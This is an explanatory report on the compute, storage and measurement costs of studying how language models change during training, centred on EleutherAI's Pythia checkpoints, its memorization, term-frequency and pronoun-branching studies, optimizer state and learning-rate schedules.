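# The compute cost of studying how neural networks change during training: public checkpoints, repeated seeds and retraining

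## What a training run leaves behind, and what it costs to make, store and measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. Most of this report concerns language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for each possible next token. At each step of training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, computes how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training a large model takes a hundred thousand steps or more. Most research on these models begins after training ends. A smaller body of work examines when an ability appears during training, whether it would appear again in a second training run, and which texts produced it. That work requires a long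 series of models from successive points in training, and often several such series, all of which cost money to produce.

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of sixteen language models, for studying how models change during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on trivia questions and simple arithmetic, and counted how often the terms in each question appeared in the training text. In the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate with those counts after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Earlier saved copies showed no such correlation, and the smaller models largely lacked it even at the end of training. If EleutherAI trained the same model again, would the change still come at step 65,000?

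The finished model's weights can show whether the correlation holds but not when it developed, because many different paths through training could have led to the same weights. Checkpoints show when the change happened in one run. Measuring how much that timing varies requires retraining with different random seeds. Similar timing in the three largest Pythia models is limited evidence, because all three were trained on the same text in the same order. If a stretch of text before step 65,000 caused the change, it would have affected all three.

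### The parts of a training run

A training run is one complete training of one model, from its initial weights to the last step. The initial weights are random numbers, and the order of the training text is usually a random shuffle. A computer generates both from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. The same seed gives the same run again, apart from small rounding differences that arise when many processors add numbers in varying order. A new seed gives different initial weights and a different shuffle. An experimenter can also use separate seeds for the weights and the shuffle, and change one at a time to see which affects the result.

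The data order is the exact sequence in which training text is fed to the model. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run has 143,000 steps, for a total of just under 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI published a script that rebuilds every batch, so anyone can look up which text a model had been trained on by step 65,000 and which text came next. Without the data order, nobody could have produced the trivia result, which required counting the terms that had appeared in a model's training text partway through the run. Biderman and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that data order can affect how much social bias a model ends up with, which is a reason to hold it fixed when studying something else.

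A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. Pythia has 154 per model: the initial weights, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

Weights alone are enough to run a model but not to resume its training exactly. Pythia, like most language models, uses an optimizer called Adam, the rule that turns gradients into changes of weight. (A weight's gradient is the rate at which the prediction error changes as that weight changes.) For every weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients *g* and another, *v*, of their squares:

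*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*  and  *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* of its gradients and *v* of their squares, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*. These averages are called the optimizer state. With β₂ at 0.999, a common setting, *v* averages over roughly the last thousand steps. Someone who reloads only the weights has to start both averages from zero, so the next steps will differ from those of the original run. Continuing the run faithfully requires the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data order and the current learning rate, which scales every step.

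### Research that needs more than the final weights

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares it to embryology, and compares ordinary mechanistic interpretability, which takes a finished model apart to find the algorithms inside, to anatomy. Researchers hope to spot the beginnings of an unwanted behaviour and step in before training ends. That is still mostly a hope, but the field does have some firm observations. The best known comes from Olsson and colleagues, who examined 34 transformers (the standard design for language models) in 2022. Kendiukhov reports that every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as a circuit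 called the induction head formed. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

Pythia's models train on 2.1 million tokens a step, so that window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380. Only one public checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. If Pythia's models go through the transition at a similar point in training, the public checkpoints can show them before it, after it and at a single point in between. Tracing the shape of the transition requires training through that stretch again and saving checkpoints more often.

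There is also some doubt about what it means for an ability to "appear" at a training step. Kendiukhov describes a dispute over sudden abilities in larger models. Some researchers attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy, and hold that a finer-grained score would rise smoothly. Others have found jumps even with continuous scores. The same doubt applies to any estimate of when an ability appears during training. Checkpoints partly address it, because researchers can test them again with a different score, using compute only for the new measurement.

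Many different weight settings can make a neural network compute the same function. Classical statistics assumes that this does not happen, so its usual measure of a model's complexity, the number of parameters, fails for such networks. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, instead uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near their current values. Researchers estimate this coefficient at successive checkpoints to look for changes that do not show up in the training error.

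Data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour would change if certain training examples were missing or carried more weight. The direct method is to remove the examples, retrain and compare, which takes a new run for every set of examples. Researchers mostly try to estimate this change from fewer runs, often using checkpoints and the data order.

### Making the run

A simple formula gives the size of the largest bill. When a token passes forward through a network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much, because each layer needs one calculation for the gradients of its own weights and a second, equally large, to pass the error back to the layer before. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

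training cost ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the largest Pythia model, this is 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The formula leaves out some of the attention layers' computation, which grows with the length of the text. It is also less accurate for very small models, where many of the parameters are in a table that turns tokens into numbers and takes almost no computation to use. Only 19 million of the smallest Pythia model's 70 million parameters are outside such tables, compared with 11.3 billion of the largest model's 12 billion.

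The cost of a computation depends on how many GPU-hours it takes and the price of each one. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, and its price depends on the processor. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page of market prices from November 2026, lists hourly rental rates of $1.64 for Nvidia's A100, the chip that EleutherAI used for Pythia, $3.10 for its successor, the H100, and $6.94 for the newer B200. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion half-precision operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion. The H100 is therefore about three times as fast for less than twice the rent, so the same calculation costs less on it than on the A100.

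At its full rated speed, an A100 would need about 19,000 hours for the 12-billion-parameter run. Real runs tend to reach between a quarter and a half of the rated speed, because processors spend time waiting for memory and for each other. At those speeds, the run would take 38,000 to 77,000 A100-hours and cost $63,000 to $126,000 at the 2026 rate. On H100s it would take 12,000 to 24,000 hours and cost $38,000 to $75,000. If a team has published the GPU-hours it used, that figure gives a better cost estimate because it already includes the waiting time.

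Such conversions go out of date quickly. In the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the rent on an H100 falls from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage*, and by then capacity without a contract had sold out. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes GPU rents as rising over 2026 while the price of using finished models fell. The indexes cover different sellers and weight them differently, so a thirty-cent gap between two of them means little. Rates of $1.64 an hour for an A100 and $3.10 for an H100 are good enough for converting GPU-hours into dollars, although a university running its own machines pays neither.

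Training a model with ten different seeds takes ten times as much compute as training it once, and the only saving is in setup work.

### Storing it

Models are usually released in half precision, which takes two bytes per weight. A copy of a 12-billion-parameter model is 24 GB, and 154 copies come to 3.7 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. All sixteen Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints each, need about 15 TB.

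A checkpoint that allows training to resume is several times larger than one that holds only the weights. Training programs commonly store each weight, and the two running averages the Adam optimizer keeps for it, at four bytes each, so a resumable checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, that is 83 GB, compared with 14 GB for the weights alone at half precision. The table applies the same arithmetic to five Pythia model sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

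| Parameters | Training operations | One half-precision copy | One copy with Adam state | 154 half-precision copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.14 GB | 0.84 GB | 0.02 TB |
| 410 million | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.82 GB | 4.9 GB | 0.13 TB |
| 1.4 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.8 GB | 17 GB | 0.43 TB |
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 14 GB | 83 GB | 2.1 TB |
| 12 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 24 GB | 144 GB | 3.7 TB |

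These sums are small compared with the cost of the run, and storage starts to matter only when someone wants checkpoints at very short intervals. Half-precision copies of the largest model at all 143,000 steps would fill 3.4 petabytes, or nearly a thousand such drives. Developers therefore usually save checkpoints often early in training, when the model changes fastest, and less often later. They often publish the weights without the optimizer state, which is enough for measuring the model but makes it harder to change something partway through and resume training.

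### Measuring it

Once the checkpoints exist, someone has to run them. Suppose a measurement needs forward and backward passes over *S* tokens at each of *K* checkpoints, and the model has *N* parameters and trained on *D* tokens. The measurement costs 6 × *N* × *S* × *K* operations and the training run cost 6 × *N* × *D*. Divide one by the other and the 6 and the *N* cancel:

measurement ÷ training run = *K* × *S* ÷ *D*

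The share does not depend on the size of the model. A measurement that takes 1% of the compute used to train a 70-million-parameter model also takes 1% at 12 billion parameters. For Pythia, with 154 checkpoints and 300 billion training tokens, a measurement on one million tokens per checkpoint takes about 0.05% of the training compute, which costs about $30 to $65 for the largest model at the A100 rate above. A measurement on 100 million tokens per checkpoint takes 5%, and one on a little under two billion takes as much compute as the training did. The share is smaller for models trained on more data, because *D* grows while *K* and *S* need not.

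Measurements that use only forward passes take a third as much compute as those that also need gradients. Benchmark questions need only forward passes, as does much of the work of probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. Estimates of the local learning coefficient need many gradients at every checkpoint, so the full rate applies and *S* is larger.

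The rule covers only passes through the model itself. If a method also trains a sizeable second network at each checkpoint, the compute for that training has to be added. Processing sequences much longer than those the model was trained on takes more compute per token. Every checkpoint also has to be copied from a server to a GPU before it can be measured, and for a very small model the copying can take longer than the measurement.

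One of the Pythia experiments shows how fast *S* can grow. To test for memorization, Biderman and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of every sequence in the training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. A run contains 146 million sequences, so using 64 tokens from each makes 9.4 billion tokens, one thirty-second of the training data. Counting only forward passes, the test takes about 1% of the training run's compute for one checkpoint and would take 1.6 times the run's compute for all 154. The actual figures are probably higher, because a GPU is less efficient at generating text token by token than at scoring existing text. The team described the choice of 32 as largely arbitrary, and estimated that trying every reasonable combination of prompt and continuation lengths would have taken about as much compute as training all the models again.

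## Pythia: one public set of runs in place of many private ones

Before 2023, most research on how language models change during training used checkpoints that nobody outside the team could examine. Biderman and colleagues give the example of memorization research, where some earlier teams had looked at a few models in isolation and others had trained models for a single paper and never released them. Each team spent compute on its own runs, and nobody else could test a second idea on the same weights. EleutherAI, using compute donated by Stability AI, set out to train one family of models carefully enough that many studies could share it.

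### Why earlier public models would not do

The team wanted public weights and data, checkpoints that could be matched to the exact text the model had seen so far, and a design that stayed the same across all model sizes. It checked six existing model families for these features. The checkpoint column below gives the lowest count for any model in the family, since a comparison across sizes needs checkpoints at every size.

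| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints | Obstacle to studying training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | 1 | Final weights only, training data not public |
| GPT-3 | about 350M to 175B | 1 | Access only through a paid, restricted interface |
| GPT-Neo | 125M to 20B | 30 | Data, data order and tokenizer differ between models |
| OPT | 125M to 175B | 2 | Training data not public |
| T5 | 60M to 11B | 1 | Final weights only |
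| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | 8 | Data available on application, some text skipped without a record |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 | |

GPT-Neo came closest on the number of checkpoints. But if a large GPT-Neo model learns something that a small one does not, the cause could be its size, its training text or the way its tokenizer splits words. When a BLOOM training run became unstable, its developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the trouble. They did not document the skips, so the exact text a given BLOOM checkpoint was trained on is slightly uncertain.

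### The design

EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, its own collection of English text, and trained the same eight sizes again on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version, every model trains on the same sequences in the same order, with the same amount of text per step. By step 65,000, the 70-million-parameter model has therefore trained on the same text as the 12-billion-parameter one.

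Pythia used the same batch size for every model, although developers usually give small models smaller batches for fear that training will fail to converge. Its batches are four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters, and the team saw no convergence problems. The larger batches also let the team train the smallest model on 32 GPUs, where the usual batch size would have allowed 4. The team also gave every model an arrangement of layers that others had reported to hurt models below about 6 billion parameters. The models still scored about as well as OPT models of the same size.

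The models still differ in ways other than size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. The 1.0-billion model has 16 layers, while its neighbours at 410 million and 1.4 billion both have 24. It also used a different 16-bit number format from the rest, because in the usual format its error rose sharply late in training and did not recover, according to the project's README file as copied on ecosyste.ms. A result that appears only at 1.0 billion parameters may be due to one of these choices.

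Training runs on the two versions of the Pile differ in how many passes they make through the data. The standard version holds 334 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion ends before completing one pass. The deduplicated version holds 207 billion, so those runs start a second pass at about step 98,700. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that step to study the effect of repetition. Biderman and colleagues found no sign on standard benchmarks that the second pass did harm, and no clear benefit from removing duplicates.

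All sixteen models have checkpoints at the same 154 steps. EleutherAI's *Pythia-12B* model card describes each checkpoint as a separate branch on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, so a user can load one by naming its step. The batch tool takes a first and a last step and writes out the token sequences the models were trained on between those steps. To use it, the user must first download the shuffled training data, which takes up about 600 GB at two bytes per token.

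### What the runs cost

Biderman and colleagues published the GPU-hours for every model size. The last two columns below are calculated from those GPU-hours, and the dollar figures use the 2026 rental rate of $1.64 per A100-hour.

| Parameters | A100s used | A100-hours | Days | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 32 | 510 | 0.7 | $840 |
| 160 million | 32 | 1,030 | 1.3 | $1,700 |
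| 410 million | 32 | 2,540 | 3.3 | $4,200 |
| 1.0 billion | 64 | 4,830 | 3.1 | $7,900 |
| 1.4 billion | 64 | 7,120 | 4.6 | $11,700 |
| 2.8 billion | 64 | 14,240 | 9.3 | $23,400 |
| 6.9 billion | 128 | 33,500 | 10.9 | $54,900 |
| 12 billion | 256 | 72,300 | 11.8 | $118,600 |
| One model of each size | | 136,070 | | $223,200 |

The largest model accounts for more than half of the total training compute, and the five smallest together account for 12%. With the compute used to train the 12-billion-parameter model once, a team could train the 410-million-parameter model 28 times.

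The 72,300 hours for the largest model are near the top of the range given by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula and correspond to about 27% of the A100's rated speed. Part of the shortfall arose because, to save memory, the training program discarded most of each layer's intermediate results and recomputed them during the backward pass. This adds about a third to the arithmetic that the formula counts.

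The paper used 544,280 A100-hours in all, exactly four times the table's total, because the team trained the models on two datasets and then retrained everything to correct inconsistent settings. In the first version of the suite, three of the sizes used batches of 4 million tokens and the others 2 million. The learning rate also fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models, but only to a tenth of its peak in the rest. These differences would have confounded comparisons between sizes. The team expected the corrections to make little difference to its findings, and reported that they did make little difference after rerunning every analysis.

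At the 2026 rate, the second round would cost about $446,000 and the whole project about $890,000. The real total was probably somewhat higher than 544,280 hours, because multiplying by four assumes that the first round ran as fast as the second, which used a faster implementation of attention.

Retraining also let the team save the initial weights and ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, which it had not originally planned to save. Saving them took almost no extra compute because the models were being retrained anyway. Without the retraining, anyone who wanted to study the first thousand steps would have had to train their own model.

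Using a checkpoint costs very little by comparison. A checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model is 24 GB, so it downloads in a little over three minutes on a gigabit connection and fits on a single A100. Scoring it on a million tokens of text takes one 900,000th of the arithmetic of its training run, because the text is 300,000 times shorter and there is no backward pass. At the training run's efficiency, this takes about five minutes and costs about 13 cents. Downloading all 154 checkpoints would take about eight hours, and scoring them would take about twelve hours and cost about $20. For the 70-million-parameter model, scoring takes about two seconds per checkpoint, and most of the time is spent fetching and loading the files.

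### Does it matter when a model sees a text?

The memorization study started from a guess by several members of the team that transformers add new information and then gradually integrate it with everything else they have learned. If so, a model should be more likely to repeat text word for word if it saw that text recently, because it has had less time to integrate it. A developer could then protect sensitive documents by placing them early in the training order.

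The team applied the 32-token test described earlier to every training sequence, in the order the model had read them. Testing the other reasonable prompt lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining all sixteen models, which is 272,140 A100-hours according to the table, so the result is based on only one definition of memorization.

If the position of a text makes no difference, memorized sequences should turn up at a constant average rate and independently of one another. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. For a stretch of training that contains λ memorized sequences on average, it gives the probability of finding exactly *n* of them:

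P(*n*) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / *n*!

The team cut the training order into groups of 512 sequences, counted the memorized ones in each group and compared the spread of the counts with this formula. If the model had memorized late text more often, the late groups would have had higher counts than the early ones, and the spread would have been wider than the formula predicts. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fit the formula very closely, with and without duplicates in the data. Putting a document at the start or the end of training therefore does little to keep a model from memorizing it. Biderman and colleagues still suggest placing sensitive text early, so that developers can check for memorization during the run.

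There is good evidence against a large effect of position, but weaker evidence against a small one. A comparison of spreads pools all the groups, and a drift of a few percent in the rate over the run would widen the spread only slightly. Plotting the rate against the training step would be a more direct check.

### When term frequency starts to matter

Earlier studies had found that fully trained models answer questions better when the terms in the questions are common in the training data. Biderman and colleagues asked when during training this effect starts, and at what model size. They used the models trained on deduplicated text.

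The Pythia paper tested arithmetic by asking each model to add or multiply a number from 0 to 99 and a number from 1 to 50. The prompts contained zero, four or sixteen worked examples. The paper compared the average accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the text the checkpoint had been trained on. For trivia, it used prompts with four examples and counted how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer had appeared together in that text.

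The multiplication results show a less sudden change than the one the team reported after step 65,000 in its larger models. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth when the prompt includes four worked examples.

| Step | 160 million | 1.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
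| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The two larger models clearly differ from the two smaller ones, but it is much less clear when in training the difference appears. At 12 billion parameters, the gap widens at every checkpoint in the table and is already 29 points at step 39,000. The checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, so even a sharp change seen "after step 65,000" could have happened anywhere up to step 91,000. EleutherAI had released 25 more checkpoints between those two steps, and testing them would narrow the range without any new training.

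The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the fully trained 2.8-billion-parameter model has a gap of 4 points instead of 66. The gap is small in the smallest models because they get almost every multiplication wrong, so there is little accuracy for frequency to affect.

During the period in the table, at about step 98,700, the models also begin their second pass through the data. The 2.8-billion model's gap grows by 20 points between steps 91,000 and 117,000. Seeing the same text again may strengthen the effect of frequency, or the timing may be a coincidence. Running the same test on the models trained on the standard Pile, which never reach a second pass, would help show which is right. The arithmetic test has 5,000 prompts for each operation, or about a million tokens even with sixteen examples in each prompt, so it is roughly the five-minute job estimated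 above. The comparison would take an afternoon on one GPU.

The next section describes a third study in the paper, which changed the pronouns in the last part of the training text and resumed training from a checkpoint.

### What the suite leaves out

At release, each model size had one seed. Biderman and colleagues considered training more but decided this would be "ruinously expensive" to do properly, at about $10 million for 25 seeds. Twenty-five copies of the eight models in the cost table would take 3.4 million A100-hours, or $5.6 million at the 2026 rate. EleutherAI later added seeds for models with 410 million parameters or fewer, which a later section covers. The effect of term frequency appears only at 2.8 billion parameters and above, where each size still has a single run on each version of the Pile, so it is unknown whether another seed would show the effect at the same step.

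Newer work has the same limit. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a phase transition, like the freezing of a liquid, in which the geometry of a model's internal states changes from one regime to another. Its evidence about training comes from Pythia-1.4B, one of the sizes without extra seeds, which is not enough to support a theory meant to cover language models in general.

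The models are also weak by current standards. They were trained on 300 billion tokens of English web pages, books, papers and code, while newer open models are trained on trillions. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four answer choices, the finished 12-billion-parameter model scores 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The checkpoints can't show when an ability appears if the finished model lacks it. The suite also has no chat training or reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to study how those stages change a model. Newer suites fill some of these gaps, usually at one or two model sizes.

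The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what researchers can measure. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines how single updates spread through a network, but EleutherAI released weights and no gradients. The paper therefore uses the difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in place of an update. That difference is the sum of a thousand updates, so it omits any movement that one step made and a later step undid.

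Optimizer states are harder to get than weights. According to the README on ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI posts them for the final step and supplies the others on request by email, because the files are large and few people want them.

### Pythia in 2026

Researchers still use the suite, mainly because no newer release combines so many sizes with one data order. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the public suites before choosing Pythia for *Learning to Read Out*, a study of the readout, the last weight matrix in a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. They needed closely spaced checkpoints around step 1,000, and a tokenizer and data order shared by all sizes. They added a newer model, OLMo-2-7B, to check a different architecture, but did not treat it as another point on Pythia's scale of sizes, because its data, tokenizer and training schedule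 all differ.

They used 32 checkpoints each from the models with 160 million, 1.0 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. One test gave a model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "are" than to "is". At step 512, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did no better than chance, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal state could already tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The information was present before the model's readout could use it. A study that dates an ability by when the right answer appears may therefore date it too late, at least early in training, when He and colleagues found the lag to be largest. A date of step 65,000 is well past that period.

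Training those three models would have taken 39,360 A100-hours, or about $65,000 at the 2026 rate. However, only one public checkpoint, at step 1,000, falls between step 512 and about step 1,600, when the readout changed most. The team also had to train new models to test whether the readout's learning rate sets the timing. It trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order. Raising the readout's learning rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap sooner. An estimate scaled down from the 70-million-parameter run puts each of these models at about 8 A100-hours, or $13. The team ran each setting only once, at one very small size, and gives limited compute as the reason.

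Other 2026 papers divide the work similarly. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) takes its language-model data from released Pythia checkpoints at seven sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and adds 139 training runs of its own. Many of those runs train small image classifiers, which need little enough compute to be retrained under different learning-rate schedules.

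Pythia's training data is useful even without the model weights. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) studied when models learn rare English phrases such as "let alone" and "never mind". In Pythia's training data, they found "let alone" about 2,900 times per billion tokens and "never mind" about 800 times. A set of models with public checkpoints learned the grammar of such phrases early in training and their meaning much later.

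## Resuming from a checkpoint: the pronoun experiment and later branches

Checkpoints rarely show why a model changed during training. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy on common numbers became higher than accuracy on rare ones. This could happen because frequency in the training text drives accuracy, or because common numbers are easier to multiply. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the text and train again.

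Branching takes little compute to test the effect of a change to training. A researcher loads a checkpoint from partway through a run, changes one thing, continues training and compares the result with the original run, which serves as the control. If the original run comes from a public suite, the researcher doesn't have to train it.

### The pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues used branching to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender stereotypes in the finished model. They took the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, loaded the weights and optimizer state from step 133,000, and reran the last 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens, or 7% of the run). They kept the text and its order the same, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also made a longer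 branch from step 113,000, which covers the last 63 billion tokens (21%). All the branches start during the second pass through the data, so the models had already trained once on the same documents with the original pronouns.

The team tested the results on three benchmarks. One of them, WinoBias, uses sentences that mention two occupations. For example, the model might read that a mover asked a librarian where the books are, and then have to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 1 means that every answer matches and 0.5 is chance. The score fell in every branch. At 6.9 billion parameters it dropped below 0.5, so the model's answers went against the stereotype more often than they matched it.

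A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, though. If "her" is the stereotyped answer to half of the questions, a model that always picks "her" also scores 0.5. A fall towards 0.5 could therefore mean that a model had become more likely to use "her" for everyone. That preference would not push the score below 0.5, so the result for the largest model needs another explanation. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

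CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often a model assigns the more stereotyped one a higher probability. This rate also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. It fluctuated considerably between checkpoints, and the team could not tell whether the models were changing or the benchmark was unreliable. To check general ability, the team also tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. The altered models did only slightly worse than the originals.

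The paper lists GPU-hours only for whole runs. The branch figures below are calculated from that list, assuming that 7% of the steps take 7% of the hours.

| Parameters | Share of run repeated | A100-hours for the branch | A100-hours from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 7% | 36 | 510 |
| 410 million | 7% | 178 | 2,540 |
| 1.4 billion | 7% | 498 | 7,120 |
| 1.4 billion | 21% | 1,495 | 7,120 |
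| 6.9 billion | 7% | 2,345 | 33,500 |
| Total | | 4,552 | 50,790 |

At $1.64 per A100-hour, the five branches cost about $7,500. Training the same five models from scratch would cost about $83,000, and the extra money would go toward reproducing checkpoints that EleutherAI already had.

### What an exact branch needs

If anything besides the pronouns differs after step 133,000, researchers cannot attribute the change in bias to the pronouns alone. An exact branch requires five things from the original run.

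The weights are the easiest part to get, but most public checkpoints hold them rounded to 16 bits. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy, because late in a run a single update can be smaller than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers. A branch that starts from the rounded weights therefore begins with a slightly different model from the one in the original run.

The optimizer state matters more. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, where *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square. A researcher who has only the weights must start both averages from zero. Adam corrects for this by scaling the averages up, so on the first step *m* equals the current gradient *g* and *v* equals *g*². The ratio is then 1 or −1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate. In normal training, much of the gradient noise cancels out in *m*. With Pythia's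 β₁ of 0.9, a weight whose gradients are pure noise typically moves by about a quarter of the learning rate, so its first step after the restart is about four times too large.

Pythia's β₂ is 0.95, so *v* averages over only about 20 steps and recovers within a few dozen. At 0.999, recovery would take thousands of steps. New training runs have the same problem, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, warmup, which starts with a very small learning rate and raises it gradually while *v* builds up. Warmup would also reduce the jolt in a branch, but the branch's learning rate would then differ from the original run's.

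The branch also has to resume at the right point in the learning-rate schedule. Pythia uses a cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the rate at step *t* of a run of *T* steps is

rate = *r*_min + ½(*r*_max − *r*_min)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

where *r*_min is a tenth of *r*_max. At step 133,000 this gives 11% of the peak rate, and at step 113,000 it gives 19%. A program that restarted the schedule from its peak would train at nine times the correct rate from step 133,000, and the damage could easily swamp any effect of the pronouns.

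Without the original run's data order, the branch trains on different text, so the comparison mixes the effect of changing the pronouns with the effect of changing the text. A second branch, trained on the new text with the pronouns unchanged, would solve this but require twice the compute.

The last requirement is the training code, with the same settings and preferably the same hardware. A different implementation of attention or a different number of GPUs changes the rounding slightly, and these differences can grow over thousands of steps. Pythia does not use dropout, but branching from a model that does also requires the state of the random-number generator, because dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step.

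An unsigned note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, argues that having all the files does not prove that a branch is exact. It recommends replaying one step and checking that the loss and the new weights match the original. Researchers can also run a longer test with Pythia's public checkpoints by resuming unchanged from step 133,000, training for 1,000 steps and comparing the result with the checkpoint at step 134,000. For the 70-million-parameter model, this would take less than four A100-hours, or about $6.

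### Where to find optimizer states

The advice in Pythia's README to email for optimizer states from before the final step is out of date for at least one model size. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* includes all 154 checkpoints of the 1.0-billion-parameter model, with Adam's averages and the training configuration. The files are in the format of DeepSpeed, the library that spread the training over many GPUs. The optimizer state is split into one piece for each GPU that held a share of it, so a user with a different number of GPUs may have to merge and re-split the pieces. The unsigned note reports optimizer files for other sizes too, but with inconsistent naming and coverage. The samples checked for the note also included the position in the learning-rate schedule and the random-number state.

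GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, takes up 39 GB without optimizer states and 268 GB with them, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. At the same ratio, the full set of Pythia-1B checkpoints with optimizer states would take up about 2 TB.

EleutherAI has also published optimizer states for a newer 6.9-billion-parameter model, the baseline in its *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*. The suite contains 18 models, most of them trained on data filtered to remove dangerous technical knowledge. Each has 101 checkpoints from the main part of training and 11 from a final phase. The baseline was trained on unfiltered data, and its optimizer states are in the format of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also has optimizer states, which researchers have used for the branches described below.

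### Schedules that make branching easy

A cosine schedule sets the learning rate at every step according to the planned length of the run. *BrachistoneLR* (2026) calls this a structural weakness, because extending the run means recalculating the whole curve. Branches that start at different steps also start at different learning rates, so a difference between them may come from the rate. A branch that starts halfway through has to run to the planned end before the rate finishes falling. A researcher who wants a shorter branch can lower the rate faster, but then the original run is no longer a fair control.

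The main alternative, warmup-stable-decay, holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. All branches from the constant phase start at the same rate, and each can finish with its own short decay. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), by Hägele and colleagues, found that such schedules scale about as predictably as cosine and let researchers reuse one run for several experiments.

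Suppose a team wants finished models trained on 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, it needs three separate runs, or 600 billion tokens of training. With a constant learning rate and a decay over the last 20%, it can train one model to 240 billion tokens and branch off at 80, 160 and 240 billion. The three decays add 20, 40 and 60 billion tokens, which brings the total to 360 billion.

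Some evidence suggests that this reduces quality very little. In *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model reached a training loss of 3.125 both with a cosine schedule and with learning-rate decay over the last 20% of the run, compared with 3.188 without decay. But decay over only the last 10% gave 3.234, worse than no decay, which suggests that gaps of this size are partly noise.

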